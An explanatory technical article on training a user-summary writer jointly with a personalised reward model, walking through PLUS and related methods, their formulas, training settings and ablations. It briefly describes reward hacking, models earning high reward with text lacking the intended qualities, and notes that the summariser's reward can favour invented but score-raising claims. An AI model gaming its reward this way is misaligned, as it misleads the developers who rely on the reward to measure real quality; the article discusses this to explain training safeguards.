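# Training a user summariser together with a reward model: procedure, failure modes and faithfulness checks

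## What a user summary does for a reward model

A reward model scores a chatbot's possible responses and is meant to give the highest score to the one a person would choose. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one the user chose. They then train the chatbot to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it in roughly this form.

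A user summary is a short text about one person's preferences. The reward model takes it as input along with the prompt and the response, so that its scores reflect that person's preferences rather than those of people in general. A second language model, the summariser, writes the summary from the user context, which is the record of the person's past conversations or choices. Developers can co-train the two models by training them in turn, each with the latest version of the other.

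### Two users, one score

Suppose Ana and Ben both ask a chatbot how a heat pump works and get the same two responses. Ana chooses response A, which is four paragraphs long with figures, and Ben chooses response B, which is two sentences long. An ordinary reward model receives the prompt and the response but no information about the user, so it gives each response the same score for both of them. Whichever response scores higher, the model mispredicts either Ana's choice or Ben's.

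The usual way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

p(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 2 points for A gives about 88%, and a deficit of 2 points gives about 12%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the difference between scores matters.

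Training adjusts the reward model's weights to maximise the probability it assigns to people's actual choices. If d = r(A) − r(B), Ana's choice contributes a loss of −log σ(d) and Ben's contributes −log σ(−d). The sum is smallest at d = 0, so the best available model predicts 50% for both users and has learned nothing about either user's preference. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same example, with one group of users who like detail and another who like concision.

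A single model also mispredicts individual users' choices when they split unevenly. If 80 users in 100 choose A, the loss is smallest when the model predicts an 80% chance of A for everyone. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) state as a lemma that, for each pair, the fitted probability of a response being preferred equals the share of labels favouring it, which amounts to majority voting. They also show that the predictions are less accurate for the minority. If each user would always make the same choice, the 80% prediction is off by 20 points for the majority and by 80 points for the minority.

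When there are many possible responses, the model has to fit all of its predictions into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the identity of the person choosing as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the choice but never reaches the model. They prove that the learned scores then rank responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. Borda count ignores how much each win matters to anyone. In their example, an imaginary college-admissions assistant has mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, but the poorer students lose a great deal. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help, because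 the proof already assumes unlimited data.

What would help is telling the model who is choosing. The user-conditioned version of the formula adds a user variable, z:

p(A over B | z) = σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z))

Now A can score 2 points above the alternative when z describes Ana and 2 points below it when z describes Ben, so the model gives each of them an 88% chance of choosing what they chose. The formula doesn't specify what z should be.

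### What the user variable can be

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to give it a user ID. Li and Zhou's group learn an adjustment to a shared set of numbers for each known user, and use the ID to look it up. This works for people in the training data, but a new user has no adjustment, so the model uses only the shared numbers and nothing is personalised. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that many datasets contain no user IDs, partly for privacy reasons.

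A learned vector can work for new users if a model can infer it from their behaviour. Poddar and colleagues train an encoder to do this from a few of the user's labelled choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that tastes vary along a few dimensions. They model each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards, so the vector is the person's list of weights, and ten responses from the user are enough to estimate it. But people can't interpret the vector, and neither can a model that wasn't trained with it. Nam and colleagues suspect that compressing a history into a fixed-length vector also reduces accuracy, though they offer this as a guess about one method's weak results and did not isolate the cause.

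One could instead put the full history into the reward model's prompt. This loses no information, but the longer input takes more compute to process, and the model has to work out again for each new pair what a handful of old choices about other subjects imply. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models given the raw history without further training did worse than the same models given no history.

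The fourth form is written text, where z is the summary itself. In one of the test sets that Nam and colleagues use, half the users like to hear about dogs and half about cats. For one user who prefers cats, their trained summariser writes that the user wants to know about cat behaviour and does not want dogs. That sentence is very useful to a reward model. A method can also combine text and vectors. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) trains a profile writer partly on how well a vector computed from its text matches the items the user later picks.

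### What text promises and what it costs

Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLPF* for summarising users in text, because people can read and edit a summary and any language model can use it without retraining. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

There is some evidence that summaries made with one model can help another. Nam and colleagues gave summaries from their small summariser to GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, and this improved its predictions of which responses people had chosen. The stronger GPT-4.1 gained about three points on two kinds of conversation and nothing on users new to the summariser. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, likewise found that descriptions of users made with one model, combined with some example choices, generally helped another.

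Nam and colleagues suggest showing people their summaries and letting them correct or delete things, but they did not test this. An edit is only useful if the reader, meaning the model or person that uses the summary to predict choices, responds to it sensibly. In co-training, the reader is the reward model. Somebody who deletes "prefers brief answers" expects longer answers to score better afterwards. Whether they do depends on how the reward model has learned to use the word "brief".

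The first drawback of a summary is that it loses information. Nam and colleagues prompt their summariser for under 50 words on most of their datasets and under 100 on the hardest, and whatever does not fit never reaches the reward model. Ryan and colleagues tested how well a 70-billion-parameter language model could predict the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. It was right 56.7% of the time with no information about the user, 53.7% with a written persona, and 62.0% with a selection of the user's earlier choices. The margins of error are about four points either way, and a smaller model did slightly better with the persona than with the examples, so the exact order is uncertain. Ryan's group also wrote their personas by prompting, without training the persona writer on prediction. Still, the results suggest that a sensible-looking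 description of a person can leave out most of what would have helped.

The second drawback is that no dataset pairs user histories with correct 50-word summaries to train on. Wu and colleagues point out that even a careful human judge would have no settled standard for writing them.

### Training a writer without a model answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each at random according to its probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete text, and the trainer gives the text a number called the reward. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights so that tokens from texts that scored higher than expected become more probable, and tokens from texts that scored lower become less probable. After many thousands of rounds, the model writes more of whatever earns reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained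 models to summarise online posts this way, giving each whole summary a single reward that came from a model of which summaries people liked.

For user summaries the reward comes from prediction. In PLUS, the co-training method of Nam and colleagues, it is

reward = log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z))

where A is now the response that the user really chose. The reward is never positive, and closer to zero is better. A summary that leads the reward model to give the chosen response a probability of 88% earns −0.13. One that leaves the reward model at 50% earns −0.69, and one that points it the wrong way, at 12%, earns −2.13.

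The reward model learns from the same expression as the summariser but doesn't need reinforcement learning, because its label gives it a right answer. Its scores also change smoothly with its weights, so calculus gives the direction to move each weight to make the chosen response more probable. Ordinary supervised training needs nothing else. The summariser has no right answer to copy. Its weights affect the loss only through randomly drawn words, and changing "brief" to "detailed" is a jump with no slope to follow. Half a summary can't be graded either, since its value for prediction shows only once the text is complete. The summariser therefore has to learn by trying out whole summaries and seeing how they score.

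A model that learns this way will take any route to the reward, including routes through bad writing. The standard restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The summariser then maximises

average reward − β × KL(summariser, reference summariser)

The reference summariser is the summariser before reinforcement learning, and β sets how heavily departures from it are penalised. The penalty for each token is β times the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. For example, if a token's probability was 5% under the reference summariser and is now 50%, the ratio is ten. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so the penalty at β = 0.01 is 0.023.

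*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives two main reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the generated text close to the kind on which the reward model's scores are valid, and it keeps that text coherent and on topic. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) found that models trained without a KL constraint engaged in reward hacking, meaning that they earned high rewards with text that lacked the qualities the reward was supposed to measure. The first reason is somewhat weaker in co-training, because the reward model keeps learning from the newest summaries, so the range in which its scores are valid moves along with the summariser.

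The strength of the penalty depends on β. Nam and colleagues used small values, 0.01 and 0.001, and the smaller one worked better on two of their datasets. By a rough calculation, moving a prediction from 50% to 88% raises the reward by about 0.57. At β = 0.01, that gain would offset the penalty for about 25 tokens that are each ten times as probable as before. At 0.001, it would offset the penalty for nearly 250, far more than a 50-word summary contains.

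### What makes a summary faithful

A summary is faithful if two things hold. The user context supports its claims, and the reader uses those claims in their ordinary sense.

Errors in the summary and errors in how the reward model interprets it can occur independently. For example, the summary might describe Ben as a nurse when nothing in his record suggests it, and the reward model might correctly interpret that description and give higher scores to medical detail. Or the summary might say that Ana likes balanced answers, which her record supports, while the reward model has learned to treat "balanced" as a sign of someone who picks the longer response. Checking Ana's summary against her conversations would not reveal this second error.

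A faithful summary isn't necessarily useful. "The user writes in English" can be fully supported by the evidence and correctly interpreted, yet not help the reward model predict which of two responses the user will prefer.

Most of the obvious checks test only the first part of the definition. For example, Ryan and colleagues asked a language model whether each persona matched what the same user had said they wanted from a chatbot. For personas from their largest model, the answer was yes 56.1% of the time, compared with 46 to 47% when they paired the persona with a random user. This is mild evidence that the personas describe the right people, but the check didn't involve a reward model, so it doesn't show how one uses them.

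The reward that trains the summariser is for prediction, and it too measures neither part of faithfulness. It contains two scores and a label. The user context is only an input to the summariser, and no term compares the finished summary with it, so an invented claim that raises the score of the chosen response is rewarded as much as a supported one. No term records how the reward model got from the summary to the scores either. The KL penalty does not supply these checks, because it penalises improbable wording, and a fluent falsehood can be quite probable.

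## Running the alternating training loop

PLUS, which is short for Preference Learning Using Summarization, trains the summariser and the reward model on a single loss:

L(φ, θ) = −average of log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z))

Here φ are the reward model's weights, which determine the scores, and θ are the summariser's weights, which determine the probability of each possible summary z. A is the response the user chose. The average is over the preference pairs in the training data and the summaries the summariser might write for each user.

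Nam and colleagues lower this loss by training the two models alternately, switching after each batch of data. They argue that short turns save compute because the summariser never spends long writing for an outdated version of the reward model.

### One round of the loop

A round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from the training data. Each example contains a user context and a new preference pair from the same user.
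2. Have the current summariser write a summary from each user context.
3. Give the reward model each summary with the prompt and the two responses, and compute the reward, log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)).
4. Update the summariser by reinforcement learning, with the reward model held fixed.
5. Update the reward model by supervised training on the same pairs and summaries, with the summariser held fixed.
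6. Start again with a new batch.

The user context usually consists of past choices, but it can also include conversations without preference labels, according to the project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*. The new pair always needs a label because both updates depend on it.

The summariser never sees the prompt or the responses that the reward model is about to score, so it has to write a summary that would help with any of the user's choices. (For the same reason, the new pair must not appear among the past examples, or the summary could reveal the user's choice.) Because the summary isn't tailored to the pair, each reward is a noisy measure of the summary's quality. Ana's record may well support "prefers detailed answers", but the pair drawn for her might differ mainly in politeness, or she might have picked a short answer that day because she was in a hurry. A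 correct summary then earns a poor reward, and only averaging over many pairs evens out this noise.

The published algorithm generates summaries once per round, before either update, so the reward model trains on texts from a slightly older summariser than the one that will produce the next batch. The difference within one round is probably slight at the learning rates that Nam and colleagues use.

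The loop returns both models, which can then score candidate responses to new prompts. A developer can also give the summary to the chatbot, have it write several responses, and keep the one with the highest score.

### Three summaries of Ana

Suppose Ana chose the long explanation of heat pumps over the short one, and the summariser could write any of three summaries about her. The numbers below are invented, but the formula is the one PLUS uses.

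| Summary | Score difference, r(A given z) − r(B given z) | Probability of Ana's choice | Reward | Pull on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers detailed answers with figures" | 1.0 | 73% | −0.313 | 0.27 |
| "Is curious and likes clear information" | 0 | 50% | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| "Prefers short answers" | −1.0 | 27% | −1.313 | 0.73 |

The summariser's update depends on how each reward compares with the expected reward. If the expected reward is the average of these three, −0.773, then the summary about detail is 0.460 above it and the summary about short answers is 0.540 below. Training therefore makes the words of the summary about detail more probable and those of the summary about short answers less probable. The vague summary also becomes slightly more probable, although it did nothing to help the prediction, because the misleading summary about short answers lowered the average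 to 0.080 below the vague summary's reward.

Each update pushes the reward model to score the long response higher and the short one lower. The strength of the push depends on the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the score difference. That size, shown in the last column of the table, is one minus the probability of Ana's choice, so the push is strongest when the prediction was most wrong.

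This is a problem when the summary is misleading. The summariser's update makes "prefers short answers" a less likely description of Ana, but the reward model's update on the same example raises the score of a long response for a user whose summary contains that phrase. If most summaries with the phrase describe people like Ben, who did choose the short response, their updates outweigh this one and the phrase keeps its usual effect. If the summariser makes the mistake often, the effect weakens and could even reverse. A reward model that has learned to discount or invert a bad description of Ana can lower the loss as much as a better description would.

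If Ben and Ana get the same vague summary, their opposite choices cancel out, as they do in a reward model with no information about the user.

Because of the logarithm, a drop in the score difference also changes the reward more than an equal rise. Moving the difference from 0 to 1.0 adds 0.380 to the reward, while moving it from 0 to −1.0 subtracts 0.620. Suppose the summariser guesses whether Ana likes detail, and a right guess produces a difference of 1.0 and a wrong one −1.0. Guessing gives a higher average reward than a vague summary only if the guess is right more than 62% of the time. At 60%, the average reward is −0.713, compared with −0.693 for the vague summary.

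Co-training can remove this obstacle. If summaries about detail are right 60% of the time, the reward model learns to give them less weight, and the score difference settles at about 0.4 instead of 1.0. The same guess then earns −0.673 on average, so it is worth making. A kind of statement therefore raises the summariser's reward only after the reward model has learned how much to rely on it. Whether the summariser is still making such statements by then depends on how quickly each model learns.

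### Spreading one reward over sixty tokens

Apart from the KL penalty, the only reward comes at the end of the summary, yet the trainer has to decide which earlier tokens to make more probable. Nam and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses an additional model called the critic. After each token, the critic estimates the reward that the finished summary will earn. A token that raises the estimate gets credit for the increase.

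In symbols, let V_t be the critic's estimate just before token t and R_t the reward at that token. The change at token t is

δ_t = R_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

and the token's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down, is

advantage_t = δ_t + 0.95 δ_(t+1) + 0.95² δ_(t+2) + …

After the last token there is nothing left to estimate, so the final change is the reward minus the last estimate. The factor 0.95 is a setting called λ. It gives each token some credit for later improvements, with less credit the further away they are. (The general formula also contains a discount γ, which Nam and colleagues set to 1, so it drops out.)

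Suppose the critic's estimate is −0.69 after "This user prefers" and −0.35 after "This user prefers detailed". The word "detailed" gets a change of +0.34. A token 20 places earlier gets 36% of that, or about 0.12.

The result depends heavily on the critic. If the critic gave −0.69 at every position, the only change would come at the last token. In a 50-word summary (perhaps 65 tokens), the first token would then receive about 4% of the credit (0.95^64). In a 100-word summary, it would receive almost none. Summaries often name the main preference near the start, so the summariser gets very little training signal for those words until the critic has learned that they matter.

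Before using the advantages, the trainer normalises them by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. For the three rewards in the example, this would give about +1.1, +0.2 and −1.3. A summary's normalised advantage therefore depends on how it did relative to others in the batch, so some summaries become more probable even when every prediction in the batch went badly.

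PPO also limits how much a single round can change. For each token, let ζ be its new probability divided by its probability when the summariser wrote the summary. The summariser maximises the average of

min(ζ × advantage, clip(ζ, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage)

where "clip" replaces any value below 0.8 with 0.8 and any value above 1.2 with 1.2. If "detailed" had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 12%. With a negative advantage it stops improving at 8%. This takes away the incentive to move further, though an update can still overshoot a little. At the first gradient step of a round, ζ is exactly 1, so clipping only has an effect if the summariser takes more than one step per round.

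Clipping slows the summariser's change in each round but doesn't cap the total change. Each round measures ζ from the probability the previous round ended with, so a limit of 20% per round compounds, and after 15 rounds a token could be about fifteen times as probable as it was at the start. The KL penalty restrains this cumulative change by penalising the summariser for ending up far from where it began.

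### The published settings

Nam and colleagues used a modest set-up by current standards. The summariser was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, both with 3 billion parameters. The reward model had 0.5 billion or 3 billion parameters and came from the same model family as the summariser. They trained both models on four H200 graphics processors using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged.

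The training data came from four datasets. Pets contains the simulated cat and dog lovers. UltraFeedback-P2 and UltraFeedback-P4 contain simulated users who value different qualities in a response, such as honesty or helpfulness. PRISM contains conversations between real people and chatbots.

| Dataset | Training examples | Past examples per user | Word limit | Rounds in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
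| Pets | 1,970 | 3 | 50 | 15 |
| UltraFeedback-P2 | 10,000 | 2–4 | 50 | 39 |
| PRISM | 20,000 | 3 | 100 | 78 |
| UltraFeedback-P4 | 40,000 | 2–4 | 50 | 156 |

The last column is calculated from the batch size, which was 128 for Pets and 256 for the rest, assuming each round uses one batch. The numbers are small; on Pets, each model would take only about 15 turns in a full pass through the data.

The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the summariser and 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the reward model, which is 18 times as high. Adam, the optimiser, rescales updates so that the learning rate roughly sets how far a weight moves per step. The reward model's trainable weights therefore move much further per step than the summariser's, although the models' behaviour doesn't necessarily change in the same proportion. Nam and colleagues also limited rewards to between −10 and 10. This limit should rarely matter, since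 a reward falls to −10 only when the rejected response scores about 10 points higher than the preferred one.

#### The prompts

The summariser's prompt contains past examples, each with the user's chosen and rejected responses, followed by a request for a short summary to guide an assistant in future conversations. The request includes a word limit. The reward has no length term, so only the prompt, the KL penalty and whatever maximum length the developer sets keep the summary short.

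The prompts also contain some of the developers' knowledge about what matters. For UltraFeedback and PRISM, the summariser is instructed to ignore the topics of past conversations. The Pets prompt has no such instruction, and the preferences there are entirely about topic. The PRISM prompt also includes a note that people tend to differ over "verbosity, diversity, and language fluency". A PRISM summary may therefore mention verbosity as much because of the prompt as because of reinforcement learning or the user's record. Someone adapting the method to new data would have to decide what guidance to put in the prompt, and a poor choice could steer the summariser away from the preferences that matter.

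The reward model receives the summary in the user's voice. Its input begins "Here is the summary of my preferences based on previous conversations:", followed by the summary, a request to keep it in mind and personalise the response, and then the conversation. This wording suits a chatbot about to write an answer, whereas the reward model only scores existing answers. It is still a sensible starting point, because a model trained to follow instructions can already make some use of "prefers short answers" in that position.

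#### What a replication would have to settle

Some settings differ between versions of the paper. The critic's learning rate is 9 × 10⁻⁷ in the version published at ICLR 2026, but 9 × 10⁻⁶, ten times as high, in an earlier version. The difference could matter because the early words of a summary depend heavily on the critic. The earlier version also limits PRISM summaries to 50 words and lacks the hint about verbosity, diversity and fluency.

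The number of updates per round is also unclear. In the ICLR version's algorithm, M_θ and M_φ are the number of gradient steps per round for the summariser and the reward model. In its list of hyperparameters, the same symbols are the micro-batch size (the number of examples a processor handles at once), and both are 2. The earlier version mostly gives a batch of 256 summaries per round and a training batch of 128 for the summariser, so one pass over those summaries would take two steps.

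The paper links to a public code repository. Anyone reproducing the results should take the number of steps and the critic's learning rate from that code, and check whether the code generates new summaries before the reward model's turn to train. These choices determine how much each model changes before the other is updated.

### Two moving targets

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model stays fixed while the chatbot trains, PLUS keeps updating the reward model, so the same summary can earn different rewards in different rounds. Suppose the summary "prefers detailed answers with figures" gives a score difference of 1.0 in one round and, after updates to the reward model, 1.5 in a later one. Its reward rises from −0.313 to −0.201. If the critic still predicts −0.313, the summary appears better than predicted, and training makes all of its words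 more probable.

Normalising the advantages removes part of this error. If the reward model improves equally for every user, all the rewards rise together and subtracting the batch average cancels the rise. But if it improves mainly for users who like detail, summaries about detail gain an advantage over the others partly because of the reward model's recent progress, not just because of their quality.

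The reward model's inputs also change as the summariser changes, though its labels stay the same. It may have learned what follows from "prefers detailed answers" just as the summariser starts to write "values depth and context". A good language model will already treat the two phrases as similar, so the earlier learning should partly carry over, but the reward model still has to adjust its scores to the new wording.

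Researchers call a reward that changes during training non-stationary. The problem is familiar from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several learners share an environment and each one's progress changes the others' rewards. Nam and colleagues chose PPO because it has performed well in that field and handles non-stationary rewards. This is reasonable, but it is based on PPO's results in multi-agent reinforcement learning, not on a comparison of algorithms for writing user summaries. A game also usually has a fixed score, whereas here one learner computes the other's reward.

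An earlier version of the PLUS paper notes in its pseudocode that another algorithm could replace PPO. This is fairly easy to try, because OpenRLHF, the open-source training framework on which Nam and colleagues built PLUS, also supports REINFORCE++, GRPO and RLOO. Instead of using a critic, GRPO and RLOO would have the summariser write several summaries of the same user and compare each one's reward with the rewards of the rest. The same version of the reward model would score the whole group, so the comparison would not depend on a critic's outdated expectations. The drawbacks are that the extra summaries take more compute to generate and that, in their basic form, these algorithms give every token in a summary the same credit, so "the" gets as much as "detailed".

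Nam and colleagues suggest several remedies for the instability, none of which they fully tested. One is to warm-start the reward model by training it for a while before the loop begins. The reward model starts as a chat model that hasn't been trained to score responses, so its first scores, and therefore the summariser's first rewards, are close to arbitrary. A natural way to warm-start it would be to train it on summaries from the reference summariser. Nam and colleagues already train such a model as a baseline, called PLUS-untrained, so this would take little extra work. However, if the early summaries are mostly vague, the reward model may learn to ignore them, and the summariser would then have no signal to learn from because its summaries wouldn't affect the scores.

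Another suggestion is to freeze the summariser after one epoch (one full pass through the training data) and continue training only the reward model. The reward model's inputs would then stop changing, so the rest of its training would be ordinary supervised learning. It would also be training on summaries from the same version of the summariser that it will be used with. The reward model could still change how it responds to those summaries. This is the opposite of using a frozen reader, which keeps the reward fixed while the summariser learns.

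They also suggest training for longer, and a little indirect evidence supports this. On the UltraFeedback datasets, reward models given each user's true preferences instead of a summary became more accurate with more than one epoch of training. One pass was too short for them to learn to use even perfect descriptions fully. But those descriptions never changed, so the result is weak evidence of how a co-trained summariser would behave over more rounds. Later passes also reuse the same preference pairs, and the reward model may memorise choices from its training data instead of learning to predict them from the summary. Anyone who extends the training should therefore measure accuracy on held-out users and conversations after each epoch, and keep the summaries from each stage to trace changes in their wording.

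## Deciding whether to train or freeze the reader

PLUS retrains its reader after every batch. A developer could instead freeze the reader, leaving its weights unchanged while the summariser trains, which gives the summariser a fixed target. But a frozen reader can't improve, so it must be able to predict choices from a summary before training starts.

Nam and colleagues trained summarisers against static reward models and got accuracies close to chance. Other researchers have trained good summarisers with frozen readers. The difference in results probably comes from what the readers could already do before they were frozen.

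### A frozen reader that picks from four options

In RLPF (Reinforcement Learning from Prediction Feedback), Wu and colleagues use a frozen reader to predict which film, book or place a person will rate next. The summariser, Gemini 1.0 Nano-2, writes a summary from the names and ratings of 50 past items. The reader, the larger Gemini 1.0 Pro, receives the summary and four candidate items, including the one the person actually rated next. The reward is 1 if the reader picks that item and 0 if it doesn't, plus a term for length.

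The four options are there because an untrained reader choosing from every film would rarely name the right one. Nearly every summary would then earn 0, and the summariser would have almost nothing to learn from.

A 1-or-0 reward can also make an uncertain guess worthwhile when the reader is frozen. With two responses, a vague summary gets 0.5 on average, while a guess that is right 60% of the time gets 0.6. Under the logarithmic reward in PLUS, a guess about Ana with the same 60% accuracy was not worth making until the reader had learned to give it less weight. The drawback of the 1-or-0 reward is that the summariser gains nothing by hedging. "Likes detail" and "probably likes detail" get the same reward if they lead to the same pick, however weak the evidence.

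Wu and colleagues trained separate summarisers on MovieLens 2015 (film ratings), Amazon Books and Google Local Review, for 15,000 steps each. On average, the trained summaries improved the reader's predictions by 13.4% over summaries from the same model before training. This appears to be a relative gain, like their other percentages, so an accuracy of 60% would rise to about 68%. The trained summaries also beat the full list of 50 items by 12.4%, at about a quarter of the length. A summary can't contain more information about the user than the list it came from, so this gain must come from presenting the information in a form the reader can use more easily.

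The same reader also did better with the trained summaries on 16 of 19 tests that used a new task, a new dataset or both. Its accuracy at predicting CD choices rose from 39.7% to 57.3% with a summariser trained on book choices. One exception was guessing a film viewer's age, where accuracy fell from 27.4% to 24.6%.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro itself to predict the next item. It reached 94% accuracy on that task but scored zero on the others. They did not train it together with a summariser, but the result gives an idea of how much accuracy may be lost by freezing the reader and how specialised a trained reader can become.

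### Training a recommender on written profiles

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*, train both the summariser and the reader. The reader in their system, LangPTune, is an embedding model that turns the user's profile and each item's description into vectors. An item's score is the dot product of its vector and the user's, and the system recommends the highest-scoring items.

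The reader trains by contrastive learning, which raises the score of the item the user chose relative to the other items in a batch. If s(A) is the score of the chosen item, and B, C and so on are the others, the loss is

−log [exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C)) + …)]

With only one alternative, B, this loss equals −log σ(s(A) − s(B)), which is the loss PLUS uses. The recommender therefore learns much as a reward model does, but with more than one rejected option at a time.

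To train the summariser, Gao and colleagues have it write two profiles of the same user, p and p′. For each profile they compute a ranking quality, U, which is higher when the item the user chose next appears nearer the top of the recommendations. They then adjust the summariser's weights to bring the two sides of this equation as close together as possible:

log [new probability of p / old probability of p] − log [new probability of p′ / old probability of p′] = η × (U(p) − U(p′))

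For example, if η is 5 and p has a ranking quality 0.2 higher than p′, the target is to multiply the probability of p relative to p′ by about 2.7.

The two models take turns training, each for many batches at a time. The recommender goes first, so it learns from the untrained summariser's profiles before it supplies its first reward. This is essentially the warm start that Nam and colleagues suggest for PLUS.

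LangPTune also has a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues include to keep the profiles readable. It measures the distance from the summariser's previous version, whereas the penalty in PLUS measures the distance from the original one. The ideal update multiplies each profile's probability by a factor proportional to exp(ηU). If the recommender stays the same, ten updates multiply it by a factor proportional to exp(10ηU), the same as one update with a tenth of the penalty. Over many updates, the summariser can therefore move far from its original way of writing in small steps that each incur little penalty.

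Gao and colleagues tested the system on Amazon data for books and for films and television. They report that it clearly outperformed profiles from untrained language models and often matched recommenders that represent users as learned vectors.

*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* introduces BLUE, which also scores profiles with an embedding model but keeps that model frozen. A frozen reader doesn't have to be a large chatbot, because a general-purpose embedding model already gives similar vectors to texts on similar subjects and so can often match a profile to an item without further training.

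### Using a chatbot's probabilities as scores

The work closest to PLUS in subject is by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*. Like Nam and colleagues, they train a summariser on preference pairs of chatbot responses. Their reader, however, is the chatbot that will later write the personalised responses. It has no separate scoring component, so they calculate the score of a response y to a prompt x from the chatbot's own probabilities:

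r(y | z) = β × log [p(y | x, z) / p_ref(y | x)]

Here p(y | x, z) is the probability that the chatbot writes y given the summary z, and p_ref(y | x) is the probability that its original version writes y without a summary. This β scales the scores and is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training chatbots on preference pairs without a separate reward model. While the chatbot is frozen, both probabilities come from the same weights, so the score measures how much the summary alone changes the probability of the response.

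Suppose a summary of Ana raises the log-probability of the long explanation by 40 and that of the short one by 10. At β = 0.01, the score difference is 0.3, which gives a 57% probability that Ana chooses the long explanation. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, as in PLUS.

An ordinary chatbot can serve as the reader without further training, unlike a new reward model, because language models already learn to estimate how likely one text is to follow another.

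Chen and colleagues first train the summariser with GRPO, using eight summaries per user, while the chatbot is frozen. In an optional second stage, they fine-tune the chatbot on the finished summaries. They freeze the chatbot first because, if it can't adapt to the summaries, the summariser has to write text that is informative by itself, which is more likely to help other chatbots too. They acknowledge that the summariser may leave out information that the original chatbot can't use but a fine-tuned one could.

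Three of Chen and colleagues' datasets contain synthetic users. In ELIX, each user wants scientific explanations at one of five levels of education. In Review, users differ in whether they like positive or negative reviews and in how concise they want them to be. In Roleplay, users have detailed personas. The table gives the accuracy that Chen and colleagues report, in per cent, for each combination of trained and untrained models, all starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

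| Summariser | Chatbot | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Frozen | 55.6 | 51.9 | 53.3 |
| Trained | Frozen | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.8 |
| Untrained | Fine-tuned | 61.6 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Trained | Fine-tuned afterwards | 80.1 | 95.8 | 72.4 |

These figures aren't comparable with the accuracies for PLUS. Chen and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the method moves the chatbot's probabilities towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, compared with the original chatbot. They define the original chatbot's score as 50%.

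On ELIX and Review, training the summariser against a frozen reader helped more than training the reader on fixed summaries. Shorter summaries don't explain the gain. Training cut the average ELIX summary from 536 tokens to 53, but when Chen and colleagues prompted the untrained summariser for short summaries, its 79-token summaries were no more useful than its long ones.

On Roleplay, training the summariser alone achieved very little. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the evidence about each user, which consists of eight preference pairs on scattered topics that often have little to do with the persona. That may be part of the reason. But a chatbot fine-tuned on the trained summaries was six points more accurate than one fine-tuned on the untrained summaries, so the trained summaries contained useful information that the frozen chatbot was not using. (Some of the other gains from fine-tuning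 have nothing to do with summaries, because the preference labels also teach the chatbot what most users like.)

#### Two ways to lower the loss

Chen and colleagues show that the average loss splits into parts:

loss = reader error + constant − information in the summary

The reader error is the KL divergence between users' true choice probabilities, given the summary, and the reader's predictions. The information term is the mutual information between the summary and the choice, which measures how much a perfect reader could learn about the choice from the summary.

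Suppose half of all users prefer the long explanation of heat pumps and half prefer the short one. The summariser writes "wants to know how things work" about half of them, and 90% of these users choose the long explanation. It writes "wants the quick version" about the rest, and 90% of them choose the short one. Without summaries, the lowest possible average loss is 0.693. The summaries contain enough information to reduce it by 0.368, to 0.325. If the reader predicts 70% in each case instead of 90%, its error raises the loss by 0.116, to 0.441.

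Training the reader can remove the 0.116. If the reader is frozen, only the summariser can reduce it, by finding wording that moves the reader's prediction closer to 90%. The summariser may also drop an informative statement because the reader predicts poorly from it, a drawback that Chen and colleagues describe.

### What the PLUS ablations compare

Nam and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or disables one part of a method to find out how much that part contributes. They froze either the summariser or the reward model and trained the other. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that the reward model predicted correctly on UltraFeedback-P2 and UltraFeedback-P4, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

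| Summariser | Reward model | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 3B | Static, 0.5B | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Trained, 3B | Static, 1.5B | 52.1 | 50.1 |
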